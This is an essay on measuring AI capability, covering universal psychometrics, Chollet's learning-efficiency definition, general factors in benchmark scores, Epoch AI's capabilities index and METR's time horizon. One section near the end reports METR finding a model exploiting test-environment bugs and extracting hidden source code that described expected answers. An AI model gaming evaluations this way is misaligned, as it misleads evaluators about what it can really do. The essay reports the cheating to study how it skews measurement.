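José Hernández-Orallo has pursued a project called universal psychometrics. Psychometrics is the measurement of mental abilities by tests, and *A short note on estimating intelligence from user profiles* (2013) defines the universal version as the evaluation of cognitive abilities in any kind of subject. *AI Evaluation* (2014) calls the full range of subjects the "machine kingdom", which includes individuals and groups, whether artificial, biological or a mixture. The 2013 definition refers to abilities in the plural, so the project does not need a single overall score.

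Hernández-Orallo and N. Minaya-Collado took an early step in 1998 with the C-test, in which subjects complete sequences such as a, d, g, j (the answer is m), each with a calculated complexity. To make complexity calculable, the test replaces Kolmogorov complexity with a measure that counts a program's running time as well as its length. Each question has one answer that is much simpler than the alternatives, which makes the choice of reference machine matter less. Legg and Hutter report that the C-test gave sensible results for people, but object that it only requires subjects to spot patterns, while an agent in the world also has to act and explore.

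In 2010, Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed a universal test that examiners could give to a subject of any kind and any speed, and stop at any time. Researchers then tried a prototype on people and on Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps a table of how well each action has worked. The environments had only three, six or nine states. According to Legg and Veness, the people did no better than the algorithm. *AI Evaluation* says the results were consistent for each group separately but less reasonable when combined.

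Legg and Veness suspect that the environments had a simple random structure that suits algorithms, so the result need not mean that people are no more intelligent than a small table of numbers. They are probably right, but this explanation brings back human judgment. If researchers reject a universal test because it ranks people too low, they are still partly using their own idea of human intelligence to set the scale. Legg and Veness rely on judgment in a milder way when they support their own test by noting that agents "expected to be more intelligent" scored higher.

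### Chollet's efficiency of learning

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, deliberately keeps humans as the reference. He first objects to measuring skill, because developers can increase it with built-in knowledge or training data. A program could store a good move for each of a huge number of video game situations, and treat any new situation like the nearest stored one. With enough data it would play well, but it could handle almost nothing unfamiliar. People who play chess well must have learned it using abilities that also apply elsewhere, which a chess machine need not have.

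Legg and Hutter would not object to the stored moves, because they would call a gigantic table of answers intelligent if it did well in a wide range of environments. Their measure favors agents that learn quickly from data, but only because slow learners miss out on reward.

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. Each task contributes, roughly:

value × skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

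The system's intelligence is the average over all tasks in a chosen scope. Priors are the share of the shortest solution that the system contains before training. Experience is the relevant new information it receives during training, measured on the same scale. Generalization difficulty is the share of the solution that remains to be found, given the system's starting state and the simplest program that performs perfectly in training. Value is how much the evaluator cares about the task.

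Suppose two systems both reach a skill of 0.8 on a task with a value of 1 and a difficulty of 0.5, and both start with priors of 0.1. If the first needs experience of 0.4 and the second needs 0.9, the first contributes 0.8 and the second 0.4, although a test of skill alone would give them the same score.

The formula requires a scope and a set of values, and Chollet says that the value of one scope over another is "entirely subjective". He cites the No Free Lunch theorem, which implies that all methods of optimization do equally well when averaged evenly over every possible problem. Any good learner must therefore suit some problems more than others. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem doesn't affect their measure because its weights are uneven, but those weights then need a justification. Humans are specialized too. People are very good at finding a short route through a small set of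 points, but at finding the longest route they do worse than a simple rule of always going to the farthest point.

Chollet concludes that researchers can at present meaningfully assess intelligence only on human-relevant tasks, and that a human frame of reference is "not only legitimate, it is necessary". He argues that a fair test should assume only the knowledge that people are born with. Drawing on developmental psychology, he lists this as knowledge of objects and how they move, agents with goals, small numbers, and basic geometry. His Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles with colored grids, relies on this knowledge and avoids language and learned symbols.

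Chollet's definition also has weak points. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) accepts his four kinds of innate knowledge as a reasonable restriction, but finds it difficult to decide how much built-in structure should count relative to experience. Chollet simply adds the two. His quantities also depend on shortest programs, so they can't be computed in general and vary somewhat with the reference machine. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence, but doubts that everything people mean by the word reduces to it. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) considers learning efficiency as a universal definition, though Chollet himself says that many definitions may be valid in different contexts.

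### Agreement across all reference machines

In each of these proposals, the ranking depends on a choice the evaluator makes. Chollet's evaluator chooses a scope and values, Legg and Hutter's a reference machine, and Hernández-Orallo's a class of test environments. One might hope to avoid the choice by ranking one agent above another only if it scores higher on every reference machine.

Another theorem by Leike and Hutter shows that agents can't be ranked by requiring every reference machine to agree. They prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, which means that no agent dominates another. If two agents behave differently, there is a first point at which they choose different actions. Some environment gives full reward for one agent's action at that point and none for the other's, and another environment does the reverse. A reference machine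 can put nearly all the weight on either environment, so the machines disagree about every such pair, including a capable learner and an agent that does nothing.

Some restriction is therefore unavoidable, though it need not be very tight. Legg and Veness found that most of their agents kept the same order across minor variations of one simple language. No comparable agreement exists for people and machines. The prototype universal test gave people and Q-learning similar scores, and the researchers who ran it found the combined results hard to accept.

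## Whether one general factor explains AI test scores

If abilities rise and fall together, different weightings give similar rankings, so the choice of weights matters less. Evidence that they do is the strongest empirical argument for a single scale. Psychologists made a similar argument about people long before computers existed.

### Spearman's general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests seemed to have little in common. He proposed that a single quantity, *g* for general intelligence, accounted for the pattern. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between human ability tests at about 0.45 to 0.50. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together,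 and 0 means that they have no such relation.)

Researchers often look for a quantity like *g* with principal component analysis. They put all the tests on the same scale, then find the first component, which is the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation among test-takers as possible. The second component captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. Factor analysis is a related method that separates what the tests share from what is specific to each.

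If every pair of *K* tests has the same correlation *r*, the first component captures (1 + (*K* − 1)*r*)/*K* of the variation. For five tests, that is 20% if they are unrelated, 60% if the correlations are 0.5 and 92% if they are 0.9. In people, the general factor typically accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation according to Ilić and Gignac's literature review, or 40 to 60% according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

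The human evidence is stronger than these percentages suggest. Krakauer notes that *g* predicts education, health and performance at work, and that independently assembled sets of tests give versions of *g* that correlate above 0.95. Two designers who choose different tests therefore rank people in nearly the same order. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect no such agreement between their Model X and Model Y, but those models had to cover every kind of mind, not just human ones.

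### A summary or a cause

Krakauer distinguishes psychometric *g*, a statistical pattern in test scores, from psychological *g*, a single capacity that would explain the pattern. The pattern doesn't imply that the capacity exists. Early in the twentieth century, the psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued that tests would correlate if each one drew on many separate abilities and shared some of them with other tests.

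A small example shows how. Suppose people have six unrelated skills, numbered 1 to 6, and each of three tests adds up four of them:

- Test A uses skills 1, 2, 3 and 4.
- Test B uses skills 3, 4, 5 and 6.
- Test C uses skills 5, 6, 1 and 2.

Each of the three tests draws on four skills and shares two of them with each other test, so if the skills vary equally, every correlation is 0.5 and the first component accounts for two thirds of the variation. But no skill contributes to all three tests, and being good at one skill does not predict being good at another.

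Correlations could also arise because abilities help one another develop, as when better reading leads to a larger vocabulary. In either case, *g* would still be a good summary of how people differ. Whether it is also a cause matters when someone deliberately changes one ability. If *g* is a cause, raising it improves scores on every test, while in Thomson's model training skill 1 does not improve scores on Test B.

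### How Epoch AI builds its index

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, publishes a single score per model called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and likens it to an IQ test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. It is similar to item response theory, a family of models that infers the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of tests from the same scores. The equation for the expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is:

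score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α<sub>*b*</sub>(*C*<sub>*m*</sub> − *D*<sub>*b*</sub>))

- *C*<sub>*m*</sub> is the model's capability.
- *D*<sub>*b*</sub> is the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.
- α<sub>*b*</sub> is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply scores rise with capability.
- σ is an S-shaped function, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*x*</sup>), which keeps the score between 0 and 100%.

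Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They adjusted the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones. This lets them compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, if other models' scores link the benchmarks used for each.

Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary, and so is the size of a unit. Ho and colleagues settled both by giving WinoGrande, a test of common sense in reading, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale GPT-4 came out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, which implies scores on WinoGrande of about 83% and 93%. On an imaginary harder benchmark with a difficulty of 2.6 and a slope of 3, they would score about 5% and 54%. Epoch AI rescales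 the published index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150. (Whether a ten-point gain means the same everywhere on that scale is a separate question.)

The equation gives every model a single capability number, even if different abilities aren't correlated across models. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't fully capture what a model can do, and say they chose it for simplicity. The index could therefore be built without a general factor, but the accuracy of its predictions is evidence for one. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions accounted for 81% of the variation on average. The index also tracked the time horizon better than most single benchmarks did.

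Some of the errors differed by company. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic and Google optimize for different things.

### How closely AI benchmarks agree

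Epoch AI also compared model rankings on 17 benchmarks, two benchmarks at a time. The median rank correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same type, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different types. A model's rank in coding therefore predicts its rank in mathematics almost as well as a second mathematics test would. However, some pairs had only five models in common, so the individual correlations are uncertain.

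Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to the data behind the ECI and found a first component that explained about half the variance. All the benchmarks had positive and fairly similar weights in it. The second component was borderline when compared with what random data would produce. Models scored high on it if they were good at operating computers and other tasks with many steps, and low if they were good at video and advanced mathematics. The top five were all Claude models and the bottom five were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness".

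Many scores in this dataset were missing, and Epoch AI filled the gaps using scores from the most similar models. This may have made the data look more one-dimensional than they are, because a model that would have done unusually well or badly on a test it never took would get a score typical of similar models.

Ilić and Gignac had earlier found an even stronger general factor, which accounted for 66% of the variation among 591 language models on 12 tests. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, well above the average for people. They expected to find four narrower abilities beneath the general factor, as in a standard theory of human intelligence, but found only one, which combined reading and knowledge.

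AI test scores correlate more strongly than people's partly because of the choice of tests. All 12 were verbal or mathematical, and none measured spatial ability, memory span or speed. Three covered general knowledge and correlated at 0.98 or more, so they measured almost the same thing. Many tests were also very long, which reduces random error and so raises correlations. Ilić and Gignac checked the six shortest tests separately and found an average correlation of 0.63. Human verbal tests, which are also alike in content, correlate at 0.55 to 0.60. The difference between AI and people is therefore probably real, but much smaller than it first looks.

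### Krakauer's rise and fall

Krakauer asked whether the general factor had changed over time. He collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 on 14 benchmarks, with more than half of the possible scores missing. For the 19 models with scores on five main benchmarks, covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science, the first component captured 90% of the variance. He then left out the science benchmark and analyzed each period separately:

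| Period | Models | First component |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

In his account, the factor was strongest while every laboratory improved its models in the same way, by making them larger and training them on more data. It weakened as laboratories began to specialize, for example in models that reason at length before answering.

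The last figure, 64%, is very weak evidence for this. Krakauer shuffled the scores on each benchmark among the models to see what chance alone would produce. With seven models, about one shuffle in twenty gave a first component of 64% or more, and with four models the test can't be applied. The 64% is therefore compatible with both no general factor and a strong one. By late 2024 the leading models were also close to the maximum score on several of these benchmarks. The small differences left between them are mostly noise, which lowers correlations even without any specialization.

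A second, somewhat better comparison uses all five benchmarks. The share fell from 92% in the second period to 77% in the third, though each figure comes from only seven models. In every analysis where he could apply the shuffling test, the first component was larger than chance would explain and the second was not.

Krakauer also argues that models trade some abilities for others. After he removed the general factor from the five benchmarks, the remaining correlations averaged −0.24. But removing the factor would by itself produce an average of about −0.25. The five weights were nearly equal, so removing it amounts to subtracting each model's average score, and each model's remaining scores must then sum to about zero. The individual correlations do suggest some real structure below the general factor, since competition mathematics still correlated positively with graduate-level science,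 and school arithmetic with programming.

### Release dates, size and shared training

Newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything, and this alone can produce a general factor. Consider four imaginary models:

| | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (2023) | 30 | 40 |
| Model B (2023) | 40 | 30 |
| Model C (2026) | 80 | 90 |
| Model D (2026) | 90 | 80 |

Within each year, the model that is better at mathematics is worse at coding. Yet the correlation between mathematics and coding scores across all four models is 0.92, and the first principal component captures 96% of the variance. Epoch AI warns of this effect in its own data, where one benchmark includes models from 2019 to 2025.

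In this example, any weighting ranks the 2026 models above the 2023 models, but the order of C and D depends only on whether mathematics or coding counts for more. So there can be a strong general factor across a long series of models and still be a real dispute about which of this year's models is ahead.

Release dates don't fully explain the correlations, though. When Krakauer subtracted a steady upward trend from each of the five benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and all the correlations stayed positive. Most of the models in Ilić and Gignac's sample were released within about a year of one another, which gives a long-term trend little time to affect the scores.

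Another possible explanation is a model's size, meaning its number of parameters (the values that training adjusts). Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied 4,395 models on 19 tasks, which ranged from evaluating logical formulas to detecting sarcasm. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after an adjustment for size. Kearns argues that the dominant factor in earlier studies largely reflects size. Most of the correlation remained after the adjustment, but parameter count is a crude measure because two models of equal size can differ greatly in how much training they had.

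It is also unclear whether size should count as an alternative to general ability. If a larger network is better at everything because it learns better, then size is a cause of general ability, much as health might be in people, and adjusting for size removes part of what we want to measure. But a larger network may instead have room for more separate skills, and the correlation with size would be the same.

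The way developers build AI models makes the comparison with humans harder still. Developers work simultaneously on many of the benchmarks their customers and rivals watch, whereas people don't raise children to do well on a particular set of intelligence tests, at least not on the same scale. Models also learn from overlapping collections of internet text. A model trained on more of the web gets more history, code and mathematics together, and its scores in all three may rise for that reason alone.

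### Deep and contingent explanations

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well models do at tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, each of which takes separate work. These abilities improve together only because customers want models that do everything and developers fund the work on each one.

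There are precedents for both narrow and broad ability in AI. AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any person and could do nothing else. Early language models learned only to predict the next word of ordinary web text, but they outperformed specialized systems at many language tasks.

Claudiness slightly favors the contingent explanation. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, in which a model carries out programming work over many steps, but this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI considers developers' spending on specialized training data for particular industries stronger evidence, because they would have little need for such data if a single ability determined performance across industries. However, developers might buy the data even if training on it also improved other skills.

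To separate the two explanations, Epoch AI proposes testing models on unusual tasks that were not in their training data and checking whether the scores follow the general dimension. If the deep explanation is right, they should. But outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't be sure which tasks count as unusual. Researchers also pay more attention to new benchmarks on which the best models do badly, which biases the selection of benchmarks against the deep explanation.

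Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBattery*, come fairly close to such a test. They gave 54 models text versions of 13 tasks from experimental psychology, such as repeating digits backward or naming a color while ignoring a word. Developers have little commercial reason to train for these tasks. The first component explained 39% of the variance in scores and correlated at 0.80 with the logarithm of model size. When adjusted for size, it explained 27%. This suggests that some generality comes with scale, without training for each benchmark separately, though the factor is much weaker than on standard benchmarks. The evidence is limited because the published tasks may have been in the training data and the sample left out closed models, which include many of the most capable.

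An experiment could test what causes the general factor more directly than any survey of finished models. Researchers could take identical copies of one model, train each on a different kind of task, and test every copy on all the tasks. If training on coding raised scores in mathematics, translation and planning by as much as training on those subjects did, that would be strong evidence that a shared ability underlies the general factor. If each copy improved only at its own task, the general factor would reflect what developers chose to work on. The results would probably fall in between, and would show how much each kind of training improves scores on other tasks.

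For now, a general factor among language models only justifies ranking models whose scores are far apart, even without agreement on exactly how much each test should count. It doesn't show that the models have more or less of one underlying thing, which is what an intelligence realist needs. It also doesn't cover machines such as chess programs and self-driving cars, which were in none of these samples.

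### What an AI factor says about people

A general factor describes how members of one population differ from one another, but it doesn't measure how good any of them are. Ilić and Gignac point out that dogs and orangutans show general factors too. This doesn't put dogs at human level or on a common scale with people.

Suppose three AI models score 20, 50 and 80 on an algebra test, and each gets the same score again on a test of judging whether a stack of boxes will fall. One factor explains all the differences among them. A person who scores 50 on algebra and 95 on the boxes matches the middle model on algebra but beats the best model on the boxes. We can rank the models without deciding how much each test should count, but we would have to decide that to give this person one position on the AI scale.

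The limited evidence suggests that abilities correlate differently in people and models. Hou and colleagues compared their results with earlier studies of people. Scores on two standard tests of working memory, repeating digits and tracking letters seen a few steps earlier, correlated at 0.32 in people and 0.08 in models. Scores on repeating digits and naming colors correlated at 0.06 in people and 0.44 in models. These are individual pairs of tasks, but when the researchers compared the overall grouping of five tasks in 345 people with that in the models, the difference was within the margin of error.

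Models that scored higher on the general dimension were not reliably more like people. The dimension was closely tied to model size, but larger models were not consistently closer to the human average on the measures Hou and colleagues chose for comparison. No people took the text versions of the tasks alongside the models, so part of the gap between models and people may come from the change of format.

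Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found a general factor across 156 models on 10 standard benchmarks, then gave 10 recent models some tasks designed to test people. One task was to find tokens hidden in boxes without reopening boxes known to be empty. Eleven people scored about 0.98 out of 1 when they could see a record of their moves. Several models had the same record and still scored near zero on the harder version with images. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a text description to the picture, although the text contained no new information. People's scores rose once they had the record, so their main difficulty was remembering their moves, whereas the models struggled to use the record.

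## Whether equal steps on the scale mean equal gains

Even when one model beats another on every test, the ranking doesn't show how much better it is. People who claim that AI progress is exponential, has stalled, or has jumped with a new model are comparing the sizes of gains, so they need at least an interval scale, on which equal steps mean equal gains. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Gregory Lewis (2026) argues that nobody has such a scale for AI capability. He applies the argument to the two measures that people most often plot to show progress, the ECI and the time horizon.

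### From a score to an ability

His argument runs as follows:

1. Evaluators start with a measurement, such as a score on a mathematics test.
2. The score is evidence of what the test measures, which is how reliably someone answers questions of that kind.
3. That is in turn evidence of what we care about, which is how good someone is at mathematics.
4. Order survives both steps if higher values at each stage tend to go with higher values at the next.
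5. Distances survive only if equal differences at each stage correspond almost exactly to equal differences at the next.
6. Nobody has shown this for AI, so the gaps between scores don't give the gaps in capability.

A test that reported the square of each system's true ability would rank the systems correctly, but equal gaps in ability would become unequal gaps in score. Someone who saw only the scores couldn't correct for this without knowing that the test squares ability.

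Some human measures have a ratio scale and are also proportional to ability. Lewis gives the example of a person who runs 100 meters in 20 seconds and is about half as fast as a professional sprinter. A football player's running speed can also be measured on a ratio scale, and faster players are better on the whole, but nobody thinks that doubling a player's speed doubles his ability. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets 4, but not 50% better.

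Lewis slightly overstates how well order survives. He says it survives as long as the correlations are above zero, but if the errors in the two steps are related, two correlations of 0.5 are compatible with a negative correlation between the score and the ability. A developer could produce such errors by training a model on questions like those in the test. With two correlations of 0.9 this can't happen, because the overall correlation is then at least 0.62.

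### How the curve sets distances on the ECI

The S-shaped curve in the ECI's equation is logistic. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, it places a model that scores 27% 1 unit below the benchmark's difficulty and a model that scores 88% 2 units above it. A gain from 50% to 88% therefore counts twice as much as a gain from 27% to 50%.

These distances come from the curve. A straight line with the same steepness at 50% gives different ones:

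| Score | Position on the logistic curve | Position on the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 27% | −1.0 | −0.9 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 88% | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 98% | 3.9 | 1.9 |

Going from 88% to 98% is, on the logistic curve, nearly as large a gain as going from 50% to 88%, but on the straight line it is about a quarter as large.

Chess ratings switched from a normal curve to a logistic one because weaker players beat stronger ones more often than the normal curve predicted. It is harder to choose a curve from AI benchmark scores, because they are noisy near 0 and 100%, where the curves differ most. When Ho and colleagues replaced the logistic curve with a straight line cut off at both ends, the fit was almost identical, with each version accounting for between 86 and 87% of the variation.

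Lewis considers the choice between such curves a fairly small problem. Even if we keep only each model's rank, the ranks correlate with the ECI at about 0.97, so the overall picture barely changes. He worries more about the assumption that every benchmark has the same curve, only shifted or stretched. The ECI needs that assumption to distinguish a large gain in capability from a small gain on a benchmark where small gains raise scores a lot.

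If we assume only that better models tend to score higher on every benchmark, we have something like Mokken scaling, a method from psychometrics. It can rank models, but any capability numbers that keep the same ranking fit equally well, so it can't determine how far apart the models are.

The Rasch model, at the other extreme, gives every test question the same slope, so one unit of ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7 on every question. This is a real interval scale, although few sets of questions satisfy the equal-slope assumption. The ECI lets slopes differ, so one unit multiplies the odds by 2.7 on a benchmark with a slope of 1 and by about 20 on a benchmark with a slope of 3. Even if a set of AI benchmarks fit the Rasch model, the units would measure success at answering the questions, which is only the first of Lewis's two steps.

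Epoch AI describes its index, the ECI, as linear, so in theory a ten-point gain should be equally "impressive" at 100 and at 140. It accepts that other things we care about may not be linear in ECI units. But people's impressions have not matched the index very well. Many thought the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was larger than the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5, while Ho and colleagues estimated that the earlier jump was about half as large as the later one. Ho's team suggested that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had made the later jump feel smaller, or that the data on early models were too sparse. Lewis's explanation is that the distances came from the curve, so there was little reason to expect them to match impressions.

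He still thinks we know more than the order, because people can often roughly compare gaps they can't measure. Iceland is more democratic than the United States, which is more democratic than North Korea, and the second gap is plainly much larger. Similarly, we can be confident that some advances in AI were larger than others, but not that one was 1.7 times as large as another.

An intelligence realist could answer that temperature once had the same problem. Steps that were equal on a mercury thermometer were slightly unequal on an alcohol one, and physicists solved this by improving their theories and instruments together. Lewis accepts that this could happen for AI but doesn't expect it soon. The thermometers differed only slightly, whereas one common measure of AI rises in roughly a straight line and another doubles every few months.

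### METR's time horizon

The measure that keeps doubling is the time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced it for METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California. METR estimates it in four steps:

1. Skilled people attempt each task, typically about four times in total. The geometric mean of the successful times becomes the task's human time, *t*.
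2. The AI model attempts the same tasks several times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or failure. The model's own speed doesn't count.
3. METR fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as human time rises.
4. The human time at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon, *h*.

The equation for the curve is:

P(success) = σ(α(log *h* − log *t*))

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in the ECI, and α sets how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. If *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%. With logarithms to base 2 and an α of 0.6, a model with a horizon of 60 minutes would succeed on about 65% of 30-minute tasks, 35% of two-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks.

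The equation has nearly the same form as the ECI's, but Epoch AI infers the difficulty of its benchmarks from the models' scores, while METR gets the difficulty of its tasks by timing people. That gives the horizon a unit from outside the test, although METR doesn't have human timings for every task. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR used an expert's estimate for 29% of its 228 tasks because it had no valid measurement. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced the current set of tasks, reports human timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

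Lewis found that the horizon roughly doubles each time the percentage of tasks a model completes rises by 6 percentage points. The two famous graphs, one a gentle line and the other an exponential, are therefore nearly the same graph with different vertical axes. Epoch AI's figures suggest a similar relationship, since a five-point gain on the ECI corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon when the index launched.

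### From 293 to 719 minutes

On the figures Lewis uses, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes. If capability is proportional to the horizon, the update added 426 minutes' worth, more than the 293 that separate Opus 4.5 from a machine that can do nothing. One update would then have been a larger advance than the whole previous history of computing. If capability instead grows with the logarithm of the horizon, the update added about 1.3 doublings, compared with the roughly 8.2 it took to get from one minute to 293.

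The estimates are uncertain. METR's earlier figure for Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 170 to 729. Lewis also acknowledges that Opus 4.6 was somewhat above trend and that the step looks smaller at an 80% success rate. But better data wouldn't remove the problem, because a quantity that doubles every six months grows more in each seven-month period than in all the time before it.

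To explain why the horizon grows this way, Lewis proposes that the time people need rises exponentially with difficulty:

time ∝ 10<sup>difficulty − ability</sup>

On this account, each extra unit of difficulty makes a task take ten times as long, and someone 0.3 units more able does every task in half the time. A steady gain in AI ability would then appear as repeated doublings in human time. The exponential growth would reflect how people slow down on hard problems, not how fast AI is improving. The account fits psychologists' finding that the times people take on tests are roughly lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve.

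Our sense of ability might be logarithmic, as our senses of brightness and loudness roughly are. In that case, capability really is growing exponentially and only seems to rise steadily. Lewis concedes that the numbers fit either steady or exponential growth. But if the exponential scale is taken literally, it must apply to people too. A mathematics PhD student would be many orders of magnitude better than a five-year-old. A machine 100 times better than the average person might still be well below the best human, so "ten times human level" would be much less impressive than it sounds.

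### Whether every doubling is the same size

Even if equal steps in minutes don't represent equal gains, doublings of human time might. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by re-analyzing METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. In METR's equation, difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian allowed any rising curve, and their version predicted results on tasks held out of the fitting better than METR's did.

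Their curve is mostly close to straight but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where tasks that take people longer are barely harder for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

Their measure of difficulty also relies on a logistic curve, so Lewis's objection still applies to some extent. But it probably doesn't affect the flat stretch much. If models do about equally well on 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, those tasks will come out about equally difficult on any reasonable curve.

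Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own improved horizons did. So METR's graph may be a good record of how able models are at these tasks, even though the times it gives in minutes are not quite right.

### Three values for GPT-5.6 Sol

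Any estimate also depends on what counts as a success. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. METR counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy that the task disallowed. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

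| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Attempt discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | over 270 hours | none given |

A logarithmic scale doesn't help much, because the lowest and highest values are more than four and a half doublings apart. At the pace METR measured for the period since 2024, one doubling every 89 days, that gap is over a year of progress. The model's rank also depends on which rule is used, since at 11.3 hours it falls just below Opus 4.6, which had about 12, but under either of the other rules it ranks far above Opus 4.6.

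There are reasons for each rule. A model that finds a hidden answer has shown some skill, but not the skill the task was meant to test. Discarding the attempts avoids choosing between these views, but it left METR with no data on several informative long tasks. METR considered none of the three values a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

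### The acceleration of 2024

The most disputed claim about distances is that AI progress sped up in 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterward. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a similar change in the time horizon, with a 40% acceleration in October 2024. Both changes roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

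Claims about a sudden change of pace depend less on the choice of scale than most claims about distance do. Smoothly stretching the vertical axis multiplies the slopes just before and just after a bend by the same factor, so if progress suddenly doubles its pace on one scale, it does so on every smooth rescaling of it. A critic who attributes the change to the measuring instrument has to find a matching bend in that instrument.

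Lewis thinks the choice of tests may have contributed to the index's acceleration. Benchmark developers try to distinguish between current models, so when reasoning models appeared, they released many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. The newer benchmarks separate models more sharply, with slopes that average about 1.5 times those of benchmarks from before 2024. If the tests shifted toward what the new models were best at, the index would have risen faster even if general capability had not.

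He finds a similar division in METR's tasks. The shortest quarter are mostly single software actions, and most of the rest are longer tasks with many steps. Models began to improve faster at about the point where they had completed the short ones. Small differences in accuracy per step matter more on long tasks, because the model has to get every step right. With ten steps, raising the success rate per step from 90% to 95% raises the chance of finishing from about 35% to 60%. A constant rate of improvement would therefore look faster once models reached the longer tasks.

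METR's method can give a model a shorter horizon when it succeeds on more tasks, an odd result that fits this explanation. If Lewis changes the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeds on all the short tasks it failed, the model's horizon falls by about 25%. Without failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve is steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) provides the main evidence on the other side. It compared several possible trends on four measures and found strong evidence of acceleration on three: the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The trend that fit best had separate lines for reasoning models and other models, with a jump between them and progress two to three times as fast among reasoning models. The result held when Epoch AI changed how it selected models and adjusted for how often companies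 released them.

The fourth measure, based on the coding benchmark WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Lewis takes this as support for his view, because a single benchmark does not join older tests to newer ones. Epoch AI suggests instead that WeirdML is unusually restrictive, since it allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a change reliably.

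METR's results also support a real acceleration, but not decisively. The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Since 2024 it has doubled every 109 days on METR's original tasks and every 89 days on the revised set. The faster pace appears in both versions of the test, though METR acknowledges that the trend is "somewhat sensitive to task composition". But both versions join short tasks to long ones, so comparing them can't rule out Lewis's seam. The close match that Nguyen and Fithian found between abilities and horizons can't rule it out either, because their model gives short and long tasks the same slope, the assumption Lewis doubts. Fitting a separate slope to each group of tasks would be a more direct test.

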